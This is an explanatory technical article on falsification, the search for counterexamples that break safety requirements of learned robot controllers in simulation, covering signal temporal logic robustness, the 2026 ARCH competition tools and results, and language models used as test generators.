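# Search-based counterexample testing of learned robotic control systems

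## How a search for counterexamples works

Counterexample testing looks for ways a robot's control system can fail before it fails in use. Engineers specify a requirement, such as a minimum distance from obstacles, and the range of situations in which it should hold. An algorithm then searches that range, usually in simulation, for a situation in which the robot breaks the requirement. Such a situation is called a counterexample, and the search is called falsification.

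A learned controller, or policy, is a program, usually a neural network, that turns sensor readings into movements many times a second. Its rules come from training, either on recordings of the task or by trial and error against a reward. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, list the common complaints that policies are hard to interpret and cope badly with conditions unlike their training data. A test exercises the whole system under test, which includes the policy, its sensors, the robot, other software and the surroundings. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, give the example of a car that must not hit pedestrians, a requirement that concerns both the car and the pedestrians.

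### Why a good success rate can hide failures

The usual way to judge a policy is to run it on a fixed set of tests and count the successes. A high count shows that the robot can do the task, but not that it will keep doing it as conditions vary. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) calls the first capability and the second reliability.

Random testing can miss failures that are rare. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, trained simulated humanoids to stand without falling. The median controller fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A tester who drew the starting poses at random would have needed over 300,000 episodes, more than the training had taken, for a 95% chance of seeing a single fall. Most people would have stopped earlier and could easily have concluded that the robot does not fall. A guided search found a fall after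 a median of 33 episodes. Better training makes the problem worse, since a better policy leaves fewer failures to find by chance. He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, start from a policy for a four-legged robot that fails about once in 2,800 runs over simulated terrain.

A policy can also fail every time under conditions that the test set doesn't include. Belov, Erkhov and colleagues (2026), in *WasserMan*, trained a policy to open a hatch with a simulated underwater robot, and it succeeded in all 90 ordinary trials. When they moved the hatch 4 cm to one side, the policy failed all 90 trials, and it failed another 90 when they moved the hatch 4 cm the other way. The task was still possible, since a scripted controller with access to the exact state of the scene opened the shifted hatch in 30 out of 30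 trials. The hatch had been in the same position in all the training recordings.

The policy never saw a shifted hatch in training, but policies can also do worse under conditions within their training range. *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) shows this in CALVIN, a widely used simulated benchmark in which an arm carries out chains of five instructions. The blocks on the table start at varied positions in training, but always at the same positions in the official test. Jiang and colleagues redrew the positions from the training range and changed nothing else. Every policy they tried got worse, and one of them, X-VLA, went from 4.17 completed tasks out of five to 3.14. Fresh task sequences from the official generator moved the scores by at most 0.11, so more tests of that kind would not have exposed the weakness.

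These two problems need different solutions. Randomly sampling hatch positions would have exposed the underwater policy's failure almost immediately, but the tests kept the hatch fixed. For the humanoid, random sampling already covered the right range but was far too slow.

### The test loop

First somebody decides what may vary, and how far. This is the search space. Kim (2026), in *ROBOGATE*, a paper from the Seoul company AgentAI, gives a concrete one for picking up an object and putting it down. It has eight quantities:

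- friction, from 0.05 to 1.2
- mass, from 50 g to 2 kg
- object size, from 2 to 12 cm
- the offset of the object's centre of mass
- error in the joint positions, up to 0.04 radians
- the number of obstacles, up to five
- the object's shape, out of four
- its placement on the table

A single test assigns one value to each parameter. The ranges those values are drawn from need their own justification. For example, a friction coefficient of 0.05 is about that of ice, and the operator of a warehouse that handles cardboard may reasonably not care how the system behaves at that value.

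To search over a signal that varies during a run, such as a push or a water current, engineers usually let the algorithm set its value at a few moments, called control points, and interpolate between them. Deshmukh, Jin and colleagues explain in *Stochastic Local Search for Falsification of Hybrid Systems* that too many control points make the space too large to search well, while too few may prevent the signal from taking the shape that causes the failure.

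The next step is to state the requirement in a form that a program can check. The simulator runs the system under test in the chosen situation and records what happens at each time step. A procedure called the test oracle then reads the record and decides whether the run passed. The oracle can be wrong. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (2026) describes a checker for a bottle-shaking task that reports success when the robot lifts the bottle 3 cm off the table, even if the robot never shakes it.

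Falsification tools compute a robustness value for each run because a pass or fail result gives the algorithm little information. Nearly all early runs pass, and a pass alone doesn't show how close the run came to failing. The robustness value is positive when the run satisfies the requirement, negative when it violates it, and near zero at a near miss. The algorithm searches for the test with the lowest value, using the values from earlier runs to choose each new test. Methods for choosing tests vary widely. A simple one changes one quantity at a time, keeps any change that lowers the value, and jumps to a random test when it stops making progress.

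The loop ends when a value drops below zero or when the search budget, a limit on runs or computing time, runs out. The number of runs possible in a given time depends on the simulator. In Kim's set-up, a run takes 1 to 15 seconds, and 30,000 runs take less than 14 hours on a single workstation.

Any result from a guided search needs a random baseline, which is a set of tests drawn at random from the same search space. Corso and colleagues call random search naive and note that it becomes inefficient or even intractable when counterexamples are rare. When counterexamples are common, random search works well and a guided search offers no advantage. The humanoid's 33 episodes are impressive only because random testing needed 110,000.

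### Signal temporal logic and the robustness value

Many falsification tools accept requirements written in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for statements about quantities that change over time. The simplest statements compare a quantity with a threshold, for example d(t) ≥ 0.05, where d(t) is a distance in metres at time t. Two operators apply such a statement to a time window. G[0,10] ("always") means that the statement holds at every moment from 0 to 10 seconds, and F[0,10] ("eventually") means that it holds at at least one moment in that window.

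Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, set out the standard rules for turning a statement and a recorded run into a number:

- A threshold statement scores its margin, so d(t) ≥ 0.05 scores d(t) − 0.05.
- "Always" scores the minimum over the window, because the worst moment decides.
- "Eventually" scores the maximum over the window, because one good moment is enough.
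- "A and B" scores the smaller of the two values, and "A or B" the larger.
- "Not A" flips the sign.

The rules can also be nested. For example, "Within ten seconds the box reaches its target and then stays there for one second" has an "always" inside an "eventually". Each possible arrival time has a minimum value over the one-second period that follows it, and the value of the whole rule is the largest of these minimums.

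Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues use a simulated car that must not exceed a speed of 120 in the first 20 seconds. Each test is a list of ten numbers, seven for the throttle's control points and three for the brake's. Full throttle at the first three points and none afterwards gives a value of +0.42. The car passes 120 just after the 20 seconds end, which the requirement permits. Full throttle throughout gives −0.21, so that test is a counterexample.

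### An arm, a box and a post

Suppose that a robot arm with a learned controller carries a box, 20 by 12 cm, past an upright post. It must keep the box at least 5 cm clear of the post for 10 seconds. In STL the requirement is G[0,10] (d(t) ≥ 0.05), with d(t) the gap between box and post in metres. By the rules above, the robustness value is

ρ = min over t from 0 to 10 of (d(t) − 0.05) = smallest gap − 0.05.

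Two things may vary: the angle of the box in the gripper, from 0 to 30 degrees, and how much closer the post stands to the arm's path than planned, from 0 to 3 cm. The budget is 50 runs. The numbers are invented, but a search could well go like this:

| Test | Box angle | Post shift | Smallest gap | ρ (clearance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 0 cm | 0.112 m | +0.062 |
| 2 | 20° | 0 cm | 0.081 m | +0.031 |
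| 3 | 20° | 2 cm | 0.061 m | +0.011 |
| 4 | 10° | 2 cm | 0.076 m | +0.026 |
| 5 | 28° | 2.5 cm | 0.047 m | −0.003 |

Test 1 uses the planned set-up. Test 2 turns the box by 20 degrees, which halves the margin because a corner now sticks out sideways and the controller keeps to its usual path. In test 3 the algorithm keeps the angle and moves the post, and the margin drops again. In test 4 it turns the box partly back, but the margin rises, so that was the wrong direction. In test 5 it turns the box and moves the post further than in test 3. The gap shrinks to 4.7 cm, and the search stops with 45 runs unused.

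The box never touched the post, so someone watching would have seen five runs without a collision. A pass-or-fail check of the 5 cm rule would have returned four identical passes before the failure, which would not have shown where to search next.

An arm that never moves also stays clear of the post, so the requirement needs a second half: at some moment in the 10 seconds, the box must come within 2 cm of its target. That is F[0,10] (e(t) ≤ 0.02), where e(t) is the distance from box to target, and its value is 0.02 minus the smallest distance reached. Say that the first two tests brought the box to within a centimetre, and that the closest approach was 1.3 cm in test 3, 2.4 cm in test 4 and 0.6 cm in test 5. For the two requirements joined by "and", the smaller value counts:

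- Test 3: min(+0.011, +0.007) = +0.007
- Test 4: min(+0.026, −0.004) = −0.004
- Test 5: min(−0.003, +0.014) = −0.003

Test 4 is therefore a counterexample to the joint requirement, even though it looked like a step backwards. A search for violations of that requirement would have ended there.

Both margins are in metres, so they can be compared directly. If a third requirement is that the grip force always stay below 40 newtons, the minimum can mislead because it compares newtons with metres. A run with 6 newtons to spare scores +6 on force and perhaps +0.011 on clearance. The minimum is then +0.011, and the force will not affect it until it is within about a hundredth of a newton of its limit, so the search could come very close to crushing the box without any change in the value that guides it. Corso and colleagues discuss the usual remedy, which is to rescale each quantity by its range,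 and note that the range may not be known beforehand. Another option is to score the quantities separately and let the algorithm choose which one to try to reduce.

### What a counterexample proves

Test 5 proves that this system breaks this requirement in one allowed situation in this simulator. The finding is narrow, but successful runs in other situations don't refute it. If the simulator or the policy has randomness, the system may pass when the test is rerun. Test 5 then proves only that the system can fail in this situation, and repeated runs are needed to estimate how often it does.

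A controller may also fail a test that no controller could have passed. To check for this, Belov and colleagues ran their scripted expert on the shifted hatch, and its success showed that the task was still solvable. If the expert had failed too, they still would not have known whether the task was solvable.

Test 5 also does not prove that the real arm would come too close. Simulators get friction, contact, delays and camera images somewhat wrong, so a system can behave differently in simulation than on the real robot. This difference is called the sim-to-real gap. A 3 mm violation could plausibly vanish, or triple, with a small correction to the physics. A real failure may also have no counterpart in the simulator, and then no search there will find it, however many simulations it runs. These limits apply fully to the underwater results, because Belov and colleagues have only simulated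 evidence and have not validated whether their images are realistic or whether the results transfer to hardware.

An unsuccessful search proves much less than a successful one. If 50 runs find no failure, there may be none to find, but the failing region may also be tiny, the algorithm may have got stuck, or someone may have set the search ranges too narrowly. More runs add confidence, and Corso and colleagues describe measures of how well a set of tests covers the space, such as the size of the largest untested gap, which give a team some principled basis for stopping. Neither extra runs nor these measures can guarantee that no counterexample exists.

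Even a successful search leaves most of the search space unexplored. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, observe that a falsification method often settles on one failure, for instance the likeliest or the worst, and leaves the rest undiscovered. A team that fixes only the box-angle failure from test 5 still does not know, for example, how the system handles heavy boxes.

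Formal verification tries to prove that no counterexample exists, which falsification cannot do. One common approach, reachability analysis, computes a set that contains every state the system could reach from any allowed starting point. If that set contains no unsafe states, no counterexample exists, at least in the mathematical model. Manganaris and colleagues point out that the two problems are logically linked, because a requirement holds everywhere exactly when nothing violates it, but verification is much harder in practice. Reachability methods need a highly accurate model of the robot and its surroundings, their overestimates of the reachable set compound from step to step, and they have succeeded mostly on small simulated systems such as quadrotors and simplified cars. Corso and colleagues consider networks with millions or billions of parameters generally too large for proofs that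 work from the network's weights. Falsification needs only a simulator that takes a test and returns a result, so it is often the only workable option for large systems.

### Failure share and failure rate in use

Suppose that the search on the arm continues after test 5, and 40 of its first 100 tests fail. The 40% is a failure share, the fraction of the search's tests that fail. Because these tests were chosen to make the robot fail, the failure share does not measure the failure rate in use, which is the probability of failure when situations arise as often as they do in real operation. If all 40 failures require a box turned by more than 25 degrees and a post more than 2 cm out of place, and this combination comes up once in 10,000 carries, then these failures add at most one in 10,000 to the failure rate in use.

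The share of tests that fail can change greatly depending on where in the search space the tests are concentrated. In Kim's experiments, a scripted pick-and-place controller failed 67% of 10,000 tests spread evenly over the search space. It failed 36% of a second 10,000, which were concentrated where the first batch had given mixed results. The robot, controller and simulator were the same in both batches. Neither figure is a failure rate for any actual factory, because the friction and mass of real parts aren't spread evenly over the ranges tested.

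The results of a search can sometimes be used to estimate the failure rate in use. Let p(x) be the probability of situation x in use, and q(x) the probability that the search picks it. Each failure gets a weight of p(x)/q(x), and the sum of these weights divided by the number of tests is the estimate. If a situation occurs once in 10,000 carries and the search picks it one time in ten, its weight is 1/1,000. He and colleagues correct the results for their walking robot in this way because predicted risk influences their choice of terrain.

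The correction requires knowing p(x), which is often a guess for a new product. The search must also give every failing situation some chance of being selected and record that chance. An algorithm that only moves toward lower robustness values does neither. Weighting also reduces precision. In He and colleagues' tests on a real robot arm, 50 weighted trials had an effective sample size of about 12.

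Estimating a failure rate also takes more work than finding a failure, because an estimate has to account for all the ways of failing, while a search can stop at the first. Uesato and colleagues used the same predictor of risky starting poses for both tasks. They needed a median of 33 episodes to find one fall of the humanoid. Estimating how often it falls, to within a factor of three and with 95% confidence, took 15,000 episodes, compared with 510,000 for random testing.

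## Which search algorithms find failures

Falsification tools differ mainly in how they choose the next test. The most useful comparison comes from a yearly competition at the ARCH workshop (Applied Verification for Continuous and Hybrid Systems), which has had a falsification category since 2017. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest results. Most of the systems are vehicles or industrial plant rather than robots, and only a few contain a neural network, but all the tools are tested on the same requirements and someone checks their answers.

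### The 2026 ARCH competition

Eight tools took part, though not all of them on every system. Most of the algorithms use random numbers, so each tool ran ten trials per requirement, with at most 1,500 simulations per trial. The organisers counted the trials that found a counterexample and averaged the number of simulations over only those trials. This average makes a tool that sometimes fails look more efficient than it is, because it leaves out the trials that used all 1,500 simulations without finding a counterexample.

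The teams run the experiments on their own machines and submit the inputs that caused failures. An independent checker then tests whether each input is in the permitted range and breaks the requirement. It could not confirm some results from FalCAuN, a tool that checks signals only at discrete points in time. It also rejected some tests of a fuel controller, but only because the file format had rounded a throttle angle just under the limit of 61.2 degrees up to the limit.

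The systems include the car with an automatic transmission from the speed example above (AT), a line of five cars in which the search drives only the first (CC), an engine's fuel controller (AFC), a pacemaker and an F-16's ground-collision avoidance. In two others a neural network does the controlling:

- The magnet controller (NN) moves a levitating magnet to a reference position. Whenever the magnet is off by more than a small tolerance, it must settle within two seconds and stay settled for one second. The search varies the reference position.
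- The steam condenser (SC) has a recurrent network, meaning one with a memory of earlier inputs. It must keep the pressure between 87 and 87.5 from second 30 to second 35 while the search varies the steam flow by a quarter of a percent either way.

The competition has two input formats. In the free format, each team chooses how to shape a signal between its control points. In the fixed format, the signal stays constant between evenly spaced points and then jumps. The figures below are for the fixed format unless otherwise noted.

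### How the tools choose the next test

ATheNA uses simulated annealing. It changes the current test at random and keeps the change if the robustness value falls. It sometimes keeps a change that makes the value worse, to escape a local minimum, but does this less often as the search goes on. ATheNA combines the robustness value with a second score that an engineer writes by hand. For the competition, its team wrote these scores by reverse-engineering each model, and a new system would not come with such scores.

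ARIsTEO is meant for simulators that take hours per run. It runs the real model once and fits a surrogate, in this case a linear formula that predicts the next output from recent inputs and outputs. It searches the surrogate for a failing test and tries that test on the real model. If the real model passes, ARIsTEO refits the surrogate with the new data and searches again.

Bayesian optimisation also fits a surrogate, but this one predicts the robustness value directly and gives an uncertainty for each prediction. It runs the next test where the predicted value is low or the uncertainty is high. The entry ConBO-LS does this for all of a system's requirements together, since a run that nearly breaks one requirement can give information about another. It has 1,500 simulations for all the requirements combined, whereas the other tools may use 1,500 for each.

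CRLFal uses reinforcement learning to train a neural network that chooses each piece of the input during the simulation, based on the system's outputs. After each piece, a monitor calculates how much the latest behaviour contributed to a violation, and the network is rewarded accordingly. CRLFal therefore gets feedback many times per simulation, whereas the tools above get one number at the end. Each trial was limited to 100 simulations. Reinforcement-learning adversaries, which react at every time step, are the main tool for finding disturbances that make walking robots fall.

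GLLMPro uses a language model, the August 2025 version of GPT-5, to generate tests. The prompt contains the requirement, the names and ranges of the inputs, and the robustness values of earlier tests. The model returns up to eight new tests at a time, and the tool discards any that are malformed, out of range or already tried.

ForeSee searches over the parts of the formula as well as the inputs. It addresses a defect in the robustness value, which the later results on mixed requirements illustrate.

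### What the results show

The table gives the number of trials, out of ten, that found a failure, with the mean number of simulations in brackets. A dash means there is no result.

| Requirement | Random | ATheNA | ARIsTEO | ForeSee | ConBO-LS | CRLFal | GLLMPro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT53: third gear holds for 2.5 s | 10 (1.5) | 10 (13) | 10 (1.7) | 10 (1.3) | 10 (4.1) | 10 (13) | 10 (1.7) |
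| CC1: last gap never above 40 | 10 (16) | 10 (33) | 10 (8.5) | 10 (39) | 10 (18) | 10 (5.1) | 10 (2.4) |
| CC2: last gap regularly reaches 15 | 10 (12) | 10 (84) | 10 (11) | 0 | 10 (15) | 10 (4.2) | 10 (1.1) |
| CC5: nested rule on two gaps | 10 (37) | 10 (92) | 10 (33) | 10 (52) | 10 (32) | 10 (4.5) | 7 (251) |
| AT6b: low revs imply low speed | 10 (472) | 9 (294) | 4 (982) | 10 (252) | 6 (782) | 10 (53) | 9 (317) |
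| AT1: speed below 120 for 20 s | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 (473) | 5 (1,132) | 10 (31) | 10 (1) |
| NN: magnet settles | 10 (277) | 10 (53) | 10 (129) | 10 (127) | 10 (76) | – | 10 (158) |
| SC: pressure stays in band | 0 | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | – |

Random testing does well. In the fixed format, it breaks 15 of 29 requirements in every trial. On AT53 it usually succeeds with the first or second test, and on CC1 it needs 16 on average, fewer than simulated annealing or ForeSee. ForeSee never breaks CC2 in ten trials, although random testing needs only about a dozen simulations to do so. ConBO-LS performs much like random testing on all three CC rows because it begins by sampling 100 points from the search space, so it breaks an easy requirement before its Bayesian part starts.

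Random testing found no failures on AT1 in 15,000 simulations. The failing inputs sit in a corner of the search space, with the throttle almost fully open for most of the 20 seconds and the brake almost untouched. If, say, six numbers must each lie in the extreme tenth of their range, a uniform draw has a one in a million chance of landing there. GLLMPro's first test was in this corner in every trial. ATheNA never found it, even though its hand-written score for AT1 rewards this combination of high throttle and low brake. A score that rewards the right direction isn't enough if the algorithm moves in small random steps and must push about ten numbers to their limits.

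CRLFal has the most consistent results in the table, but learning may not explain all of them. It updates its networks on batches of 64 steps. In the line of cars, a simulation has 20 control points, so four or five simulations yield only 80 to 100 steps, and the network has barely begun to train. Its quick successes on the CC rows probably come from the inputs that a nearly untrained network produces, which may well be extreme. CC4, a harder rule on the gap between the last two cars, is better evidence for the method. Random testing never finds a violation of CC4, while CRLFal finds one in eight of ten trials, after 44 simulations on average. ForeSee also succeeds in eight trials, but needs 523 simulations on average.

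The format of the inputs can matter as much as the algorithm. AT51 requires the gearbox to stay in first gear for at least 2.5 seconds after shifting into it. With the free format, random testing found a violation in only one of ten trials, after 923 simulations. With inputs that jump, it found one in every trial, after about 20 simulations. ConBO-LS went from no successful trials to ten, probably because it used smooth curves between control points in the free format. If a search finds nothing, it may be better to change the shape of the signals before changing the algorithm.

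Every tool with a result finds a failure of the magnet controller in all ten trials, which isn't surprising because the fixed format leaves only three numbers to search. The task becomes harder when the organisers loosen the tolerance, which leaves fewer failures to find. ForeSee then succeeds in five trials and ConBO-LS in none, while GLLMPro still succeeds in all ten, after 170 simulations on average.

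No tool found a failure in the steam condenser in 2026, but this does not show that its network is safe. FReaK, which did not enter that year, found a failure in all ten trials in 2025, using 45 simulations on average, according to results listed by Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues. It was also the best tool that year on 20 of the 21 requirements they compare. FReaK fits a surrogate model that is linear in a larger set of artificial variables, computes every state the surrogate can reach, and solves for the input with the lowest robustness value. Khandait and colleagues decline to name a winner for 2026, and their data support that decision, but FReaK's absence is a large part of the reason no tool stood out.

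FReaK and ARIsTEO both search a surrogate that takes less computation to run than the original system, then check the result on the original. In the free format, FReaK found a violation of AT1 in every trial with about five simulations, and ARIsTEO never found one. Advice to use a surrogate is therefore of little use unless the surrogate can represent the behaviour that leads to the failure. Whether FReaK's kind of surrogate could do so for a robot with cameras and contact forces is an open question.

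### The scale problem

AT6a states that if the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute for 30 seconds, the car's speed must stay below 35 for the first four. To break it, the car has to get fast early while the engine turns slowly. "If A then B" means "not A, or B", and "or" takes the larger value, so

ρ = max(highest revs − 3,000, 35 − highest speed in the first 4 s).

Suppose the engine revs peak at 4,500 in two runs, but the car reaches a speed of 45 in the first and only 20 in the second. The first run's value is max(1,500, −10) = 1,500, and the second's is max(1,500, 15) = 1,500. The first run is much closer to a failure because it has already reached the required speed, but both runs have the same value. Speed affects the value only when the revs are within about 15 of the limit. Until then the algorithm just lowers the revs, most easily by driving slowly, which leads away from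 the failure.

This is the same scale problem that hid the grip force behind the clearance in the box-carrying example. ForeSee avoids comparing the two numbers by scoring only one part of the formula numerically and treating the rest as true or false. It chooses which part to score using Monte Carlo tree search, a method known from game-playing programs, with each choice of a part counting as a move. ForeSee tries a move with a short numerical search, then runs more simulations on the moves that lowered the value most, while still occasionally trying the others.

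ForeSee has a modest advantage over random testing. On AT6a it needs 108 simulations on average, against 157 for random testing, and on AT6b it needs 252 against 472. With the free input format, random testing needs only 74 and 251, so the advantage on these two disappears. CRLFal needs 34 and 53 without any special treatment of scales.

### Part-X and its probabilistic guarantee

Part-X, another algorithm from the team that entered ConBO-LS, estimates how much of the search space fails, so that testers have more to report when a search finds no failures. It tests 20 points and fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a prediction and an uncertainty for every untested point. If the model predicts with high confidence that a region passes everywhere or fails everywhere, Part-X labels the region as passing or failing. Otherwise it cuts the region in two, tests more points in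 each half and fits new models there. When the budget of 2,000 simulations runs out, Part-X adds up the volume of the failing regions and draws many samples from the fitted models to put a 95% confidence interval around the total.

For AT1 the interval runs from zero to 0.056% of the search space, which shows that the failing region is small. By comparison, 1,500 random tests without a failure would only support an upper limit of about 0.2%. Part-X also finds a counterexample in each of its ten trials, after 31 simulations on average.

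Other intervals are hard to believe. Part-X found a failure of AT52, the rule on second gear, in all ten trials and still reported an interval from zero to zero. Random testing breaks the same requirement after 74 tests on average, which suggests that somewhat over 1% of the space fails. For CC1, the interval is 28% to 89%, while the random results suggest about 6%. Part-X also reports an upper limit of zero in the free format for the steam condenser, which FReaK broke. Differences in how the tools set up their inputs could explain part of this. But the guarantee also depends on the fitted models. If a model misses a narrow failing region between its test points, the interval will miss it too. Khandait and colleagues do not analyze these figures in depth.

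Like a failure share, the interval describes volume in the search space, so it can be read as a failure rate in use only if real situations are spread evenly over that space.

### Language models as falsifiers

Results from a similar tool suggest that GLLMPro's first-try success on AT1 was not luck. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues built the tool around a smaller model, gpt-5-mini, and tested it on 21 ARCH requirements in the free format, allowing 100 simulations per trial instead of 1,500. On six requirements, it found a counterexample with the first simulation in every trial. They ranked tools by the number of successful trials, then by the number of simulations, and their tool equalled or beat every 2025 tool on 14 of the 21 requirements.

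An ordinary optimiser can't do that except by luck, since it has no information before its first test. A language model can use the names of the signals. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues examined an open model's reasoning on AT1 and found that it had negated the requirement, giving a speed above 120, and concluded that this takes full throttle and no brake. On AT6a it worked out that the revs must stay low while the speed rises early. This kind of reasoning avoids the scale problem because the model reads the formula itself, not just the single number computed from it.

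An experiment with the still smaller gpt-5-nano tested how much each piece of information helps by adding them to the prompt step by step. With numbered inputs and bare robustness values, the model needed 25 simulations on AT1 and found no counterexample in one of ten trials. With the input names and the requirement's formula, it needed an average of 1.4 simulations and succeeded in every trial. On AT6b, the names and formula raised the number of successful trials from five to nine. Adding samples of the output signals raised it to ten, with an average of 14 simulations, and adding the time that determined the robustness value reduced that average to nine simulations. More context didn't always help, since on CC5 the model succeeded in ten trials with the bare prompt and seven with the full one.

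Random testing found no violation of a second requirement on the magnet controller, called NNx, in any of ten trials. The language model's first test violated it every time, even with the bare prompt, which contained no names and no formula, so reasoning can't explain this result. More likely, the first numbers a language model tends to produce, perhaps round or constant ones, happen to violate this requirement. The benchmarks have also been public for years, so the model's training data may have included discussions of them. The effect of the names on AT1 fits reasoning and memory equally well, and a fair test would need unpublished systems.

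Language models do badly where the names carry little information. On the ordinary magnet requirement, gpt-5-mini found a counterexample in one trial out of ten, while random testing found one in all ten, with 39 simulations on average. gpt-5-mini also never found a counterexample to AT51 or AT54. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues attribute this to the gears, which are whole numbers and create plateaus where the robustness value doesn't change. That can't be the whole reason, because GLLMPro found counterexamples to both requirements in every trial with inputs that jump. Random testing did too, and was more than three times as fast on AT54.

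A search that needs fewer simulations can still take longer. A round with gpt-5-mini took about 82 seconds on the transmission. If each run takes 1 to 15 seconds, the range Kim reports for a pick-and-place robot, a computer could run between 5 and 80 random tests in that time. The language model is worth using when a simulation takes minutes, or when random tests would almost never find the failure. Both tools used models from 2025, and larger models with more reasoning generally did better in the study, so newer ones may well change this comparison.

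### Changing the scene instead of the signal

The ARCH tools all search over a fixed list of numbers, which suits a throttle setting better than the layout of a room. The number of obstacles may vary from scene to scene, and a tester can't freely choose the readings from a camera or laser scanner, because they depend on where the robot has gone. *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues, 2024) therefore searches over scenes, using a method from motion planning, the branch of robotics that finds a path for an arm or a vehicle.

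A standard motion planner searches for a series of movements that takes a robot from a start to a goal. It can also search for failures if each "position" is a whole simulated run, made up of the scene, the robot's path through it and everything its sensors recorded. A "movement" is then a small edit to the scene, such as adding, removing or replacing an obstacle, and the "goal" is any run that breaks the requirement. The planner can grow a tree of edited scenes from one starting scene until a branch reaches a failure. It needs only a pass or fail result for each run, though it can use a finer score if one exists.

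The tree also saves computing time. If a run lasts 20 seconds and a new obstacle comes into the scanner's view after 15, the first 15 seconds are unchanged, so the simulator recomputes only the last five. Elimelech and colleagues therefore count queries to the controller rather than complete simulations. In their experiment with a simulated car that steers by laser scanner along an obstructed track, their method beat the alternatives they tried.

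The saving depends on the robot seeing only part of its surroundings. An arm with a camera above the table sees every object from the start, so any edit to the scene requires a complete new run. Growing a tree of scenes could still be useful there, but without this saving. Genetic search also builds new scenes from old ones, by combining pairs of them. The next section covers its use on a box-packing robot.

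### Robot arms trained by reinforcement learning

*Towards Building AI-CPS with NVIDIA Isaac Sim* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2023), presented at a software engineering conference in April 2024, applies falsification to robot manipulation. It introduces a benchmark built on NVIDIA's robot simulator, in which a seven-jointed Franka arm performs eight tasks: reaching a point, stacking cubes, putting a peg in a hole, balancing a ball on a tray, catching a ball, pushing a ball into a hole, opening a door and placing a cloth on a table.

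The team tried five reinforcement learning algorithms, and only TRPO and PPO produced controllers that worked. For each task, the team wrote two kinds of requirement in STL, one defining success and the other describing dangerous behaviour, meaning that the arm is close to failing the task. According to the project page *RQ2*, the controllers succeeded in more than 90% of 100 random trials on nearly every task. The exceptions were PPO's controllers for the peg (85%) and the door (89%).

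The search varied the starting position of the object or of the target. The team compared three ways of choosing it, with 30 trials per controller and at most 300 simulations per trial. Random testing was the baseline. Nelder–Mead keeps a small cluster of tests and repeatedly replaces the worst one with its mirror image on the other side of the cluster, so it moves toward lower robustness values without computing gradients. Dual annealing combines long random jumps with local refinement. It performed best overall, though random testing beat it by one successful trial on two tasks, pushing the ball and inserting the peg, both with TRPO's controllers. Nelder–Mead did poorly, probably because the robustness value has many local minima and the cluster settles into one of them.

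Success rates like these make random testing hard to beat. If a controller fails from 1% of starting positions, 300 random tests miss every failure only about 5% of the time. If it fails from 5% of them, that chance is less than one in a million. Counting the trials that find a failure can therefore separate the methods only on tasks where the controller hardly ever fails. On other tasks, the number of simulations needed to find a failure would be the better measure, but even there a search algorithm could save little, since a few dozen random runs would be enough.

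The benchmark showed that well-trained controllers with high rewards still fail from some permitted starting positions in simulation, but it did not show that the real arm would fail too. The team plans to study this sim-to-real gap in future work and set up two physical Franka arms to do so.

### The 2022 doubts about learned controllers

In *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI*, Song, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested whether falsification works on learned controllers. They took nine industrial models, including a cruise control, a parking assistant, a chemical reactor, a rocket landing and a wind turbine, and replaced the conventional controllers with ones trained by reinforcement learning. They then ran four search algorithms from Breach and S-TaLiRo, the two standard toolboxes of the time, and concluded that existing methods were not effective enough for AI controllers.

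The fuel controller is the clearest example. According to the study's results page *RQ2*, a version of Nelder–Mead with restarts found a failure in the PPO-trained controller in all 30 trials. CMA-ES, which samples a group of tests and then shifts its sampling towards the best ones, succeeded in 10. Simulated annealing and SOAR never succeeded, but they did better than the other two methods on the same engine with its conventional controller. So a tool's record on a conventional controller is a poor guide to how it will do on a learned one, even if the physics stays the same. Song and colleagues suspect that learned controllers give the search more local minima and more abrupt changes.

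Their broader conclusion is harder to support. None of the four algorithms found a failure in any of the three learned controllers for the chemical reactor, while three of the four found one in the conventional controller in every trial. The search may have been too weak, or the learned controllers may have been better. Showing that the search was too weak would require finding a failure that it missed.

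*Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems* (2024) introduced Synthify, a tool that writes a small proxy program to imitate the neural network with one or a few linear control rules. The proxy runs much faster than the network, so simulated annealing can run many more tests. If the requirement has several parts, Synthify usually works on the part that looks most promising and occasionally picks one at random, which also avoids comparing margins in different units. On eight systems, its success rate was on average 83.5% higher than that of PSY-TaLiRo, the toolbox that also contains ConBO-LS.

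ARIsTEO approximates the whole system, whereas Synthify approximates only the controller and keeps the original physics simulation. Replacing only the controller helps if the network is the slow part. When a small network pushes objects around in a detailed contact simulation, the physics takes most of the time, so a faster controller would save little time.

The 2022 result is best read as limited to the four algorithms tested, with 300 simulations per trial. Since then, FReaK has found counterexamples for the network-controlled magnet and condenser in every trial, and tools based on reinforcement learning and language models have appeared. In robotics, the search has moved on to policies that work from camera images, where surrogate models guide the generation of whole scenes.

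### Matching the algorithm to the problem

Random testing should come first, along with some tests that set several quantities to their limits at once. If 300 random tests find no failures, the failure rate is probably below 1%, and a guided search is worth trying.

The choice of algorithm then depends on what makes the failure rare. If the failure needs an extreme combination of quantities whose meaning is obvious, a language model is likely to find it quickly, and an engineer might find it within an hour. If it needs the right input at the right moment, as in CC4, a method that adapts its input during the run has an advantage over one that fixes the whole signal beforehand. If simulations are slow and only a few numbers vary, surrogates and Bayesian optimisation make sense. On the magnet controller, where three numbers vary, ConBO-LS needed 76 simulations and random testing needed 277.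 But ConBO-LS did worse than random testing on AT6b, which has more numbers and two different scales. If the number of objects in a scene can change, editing the scene is more natural than representing it as a fixed list.

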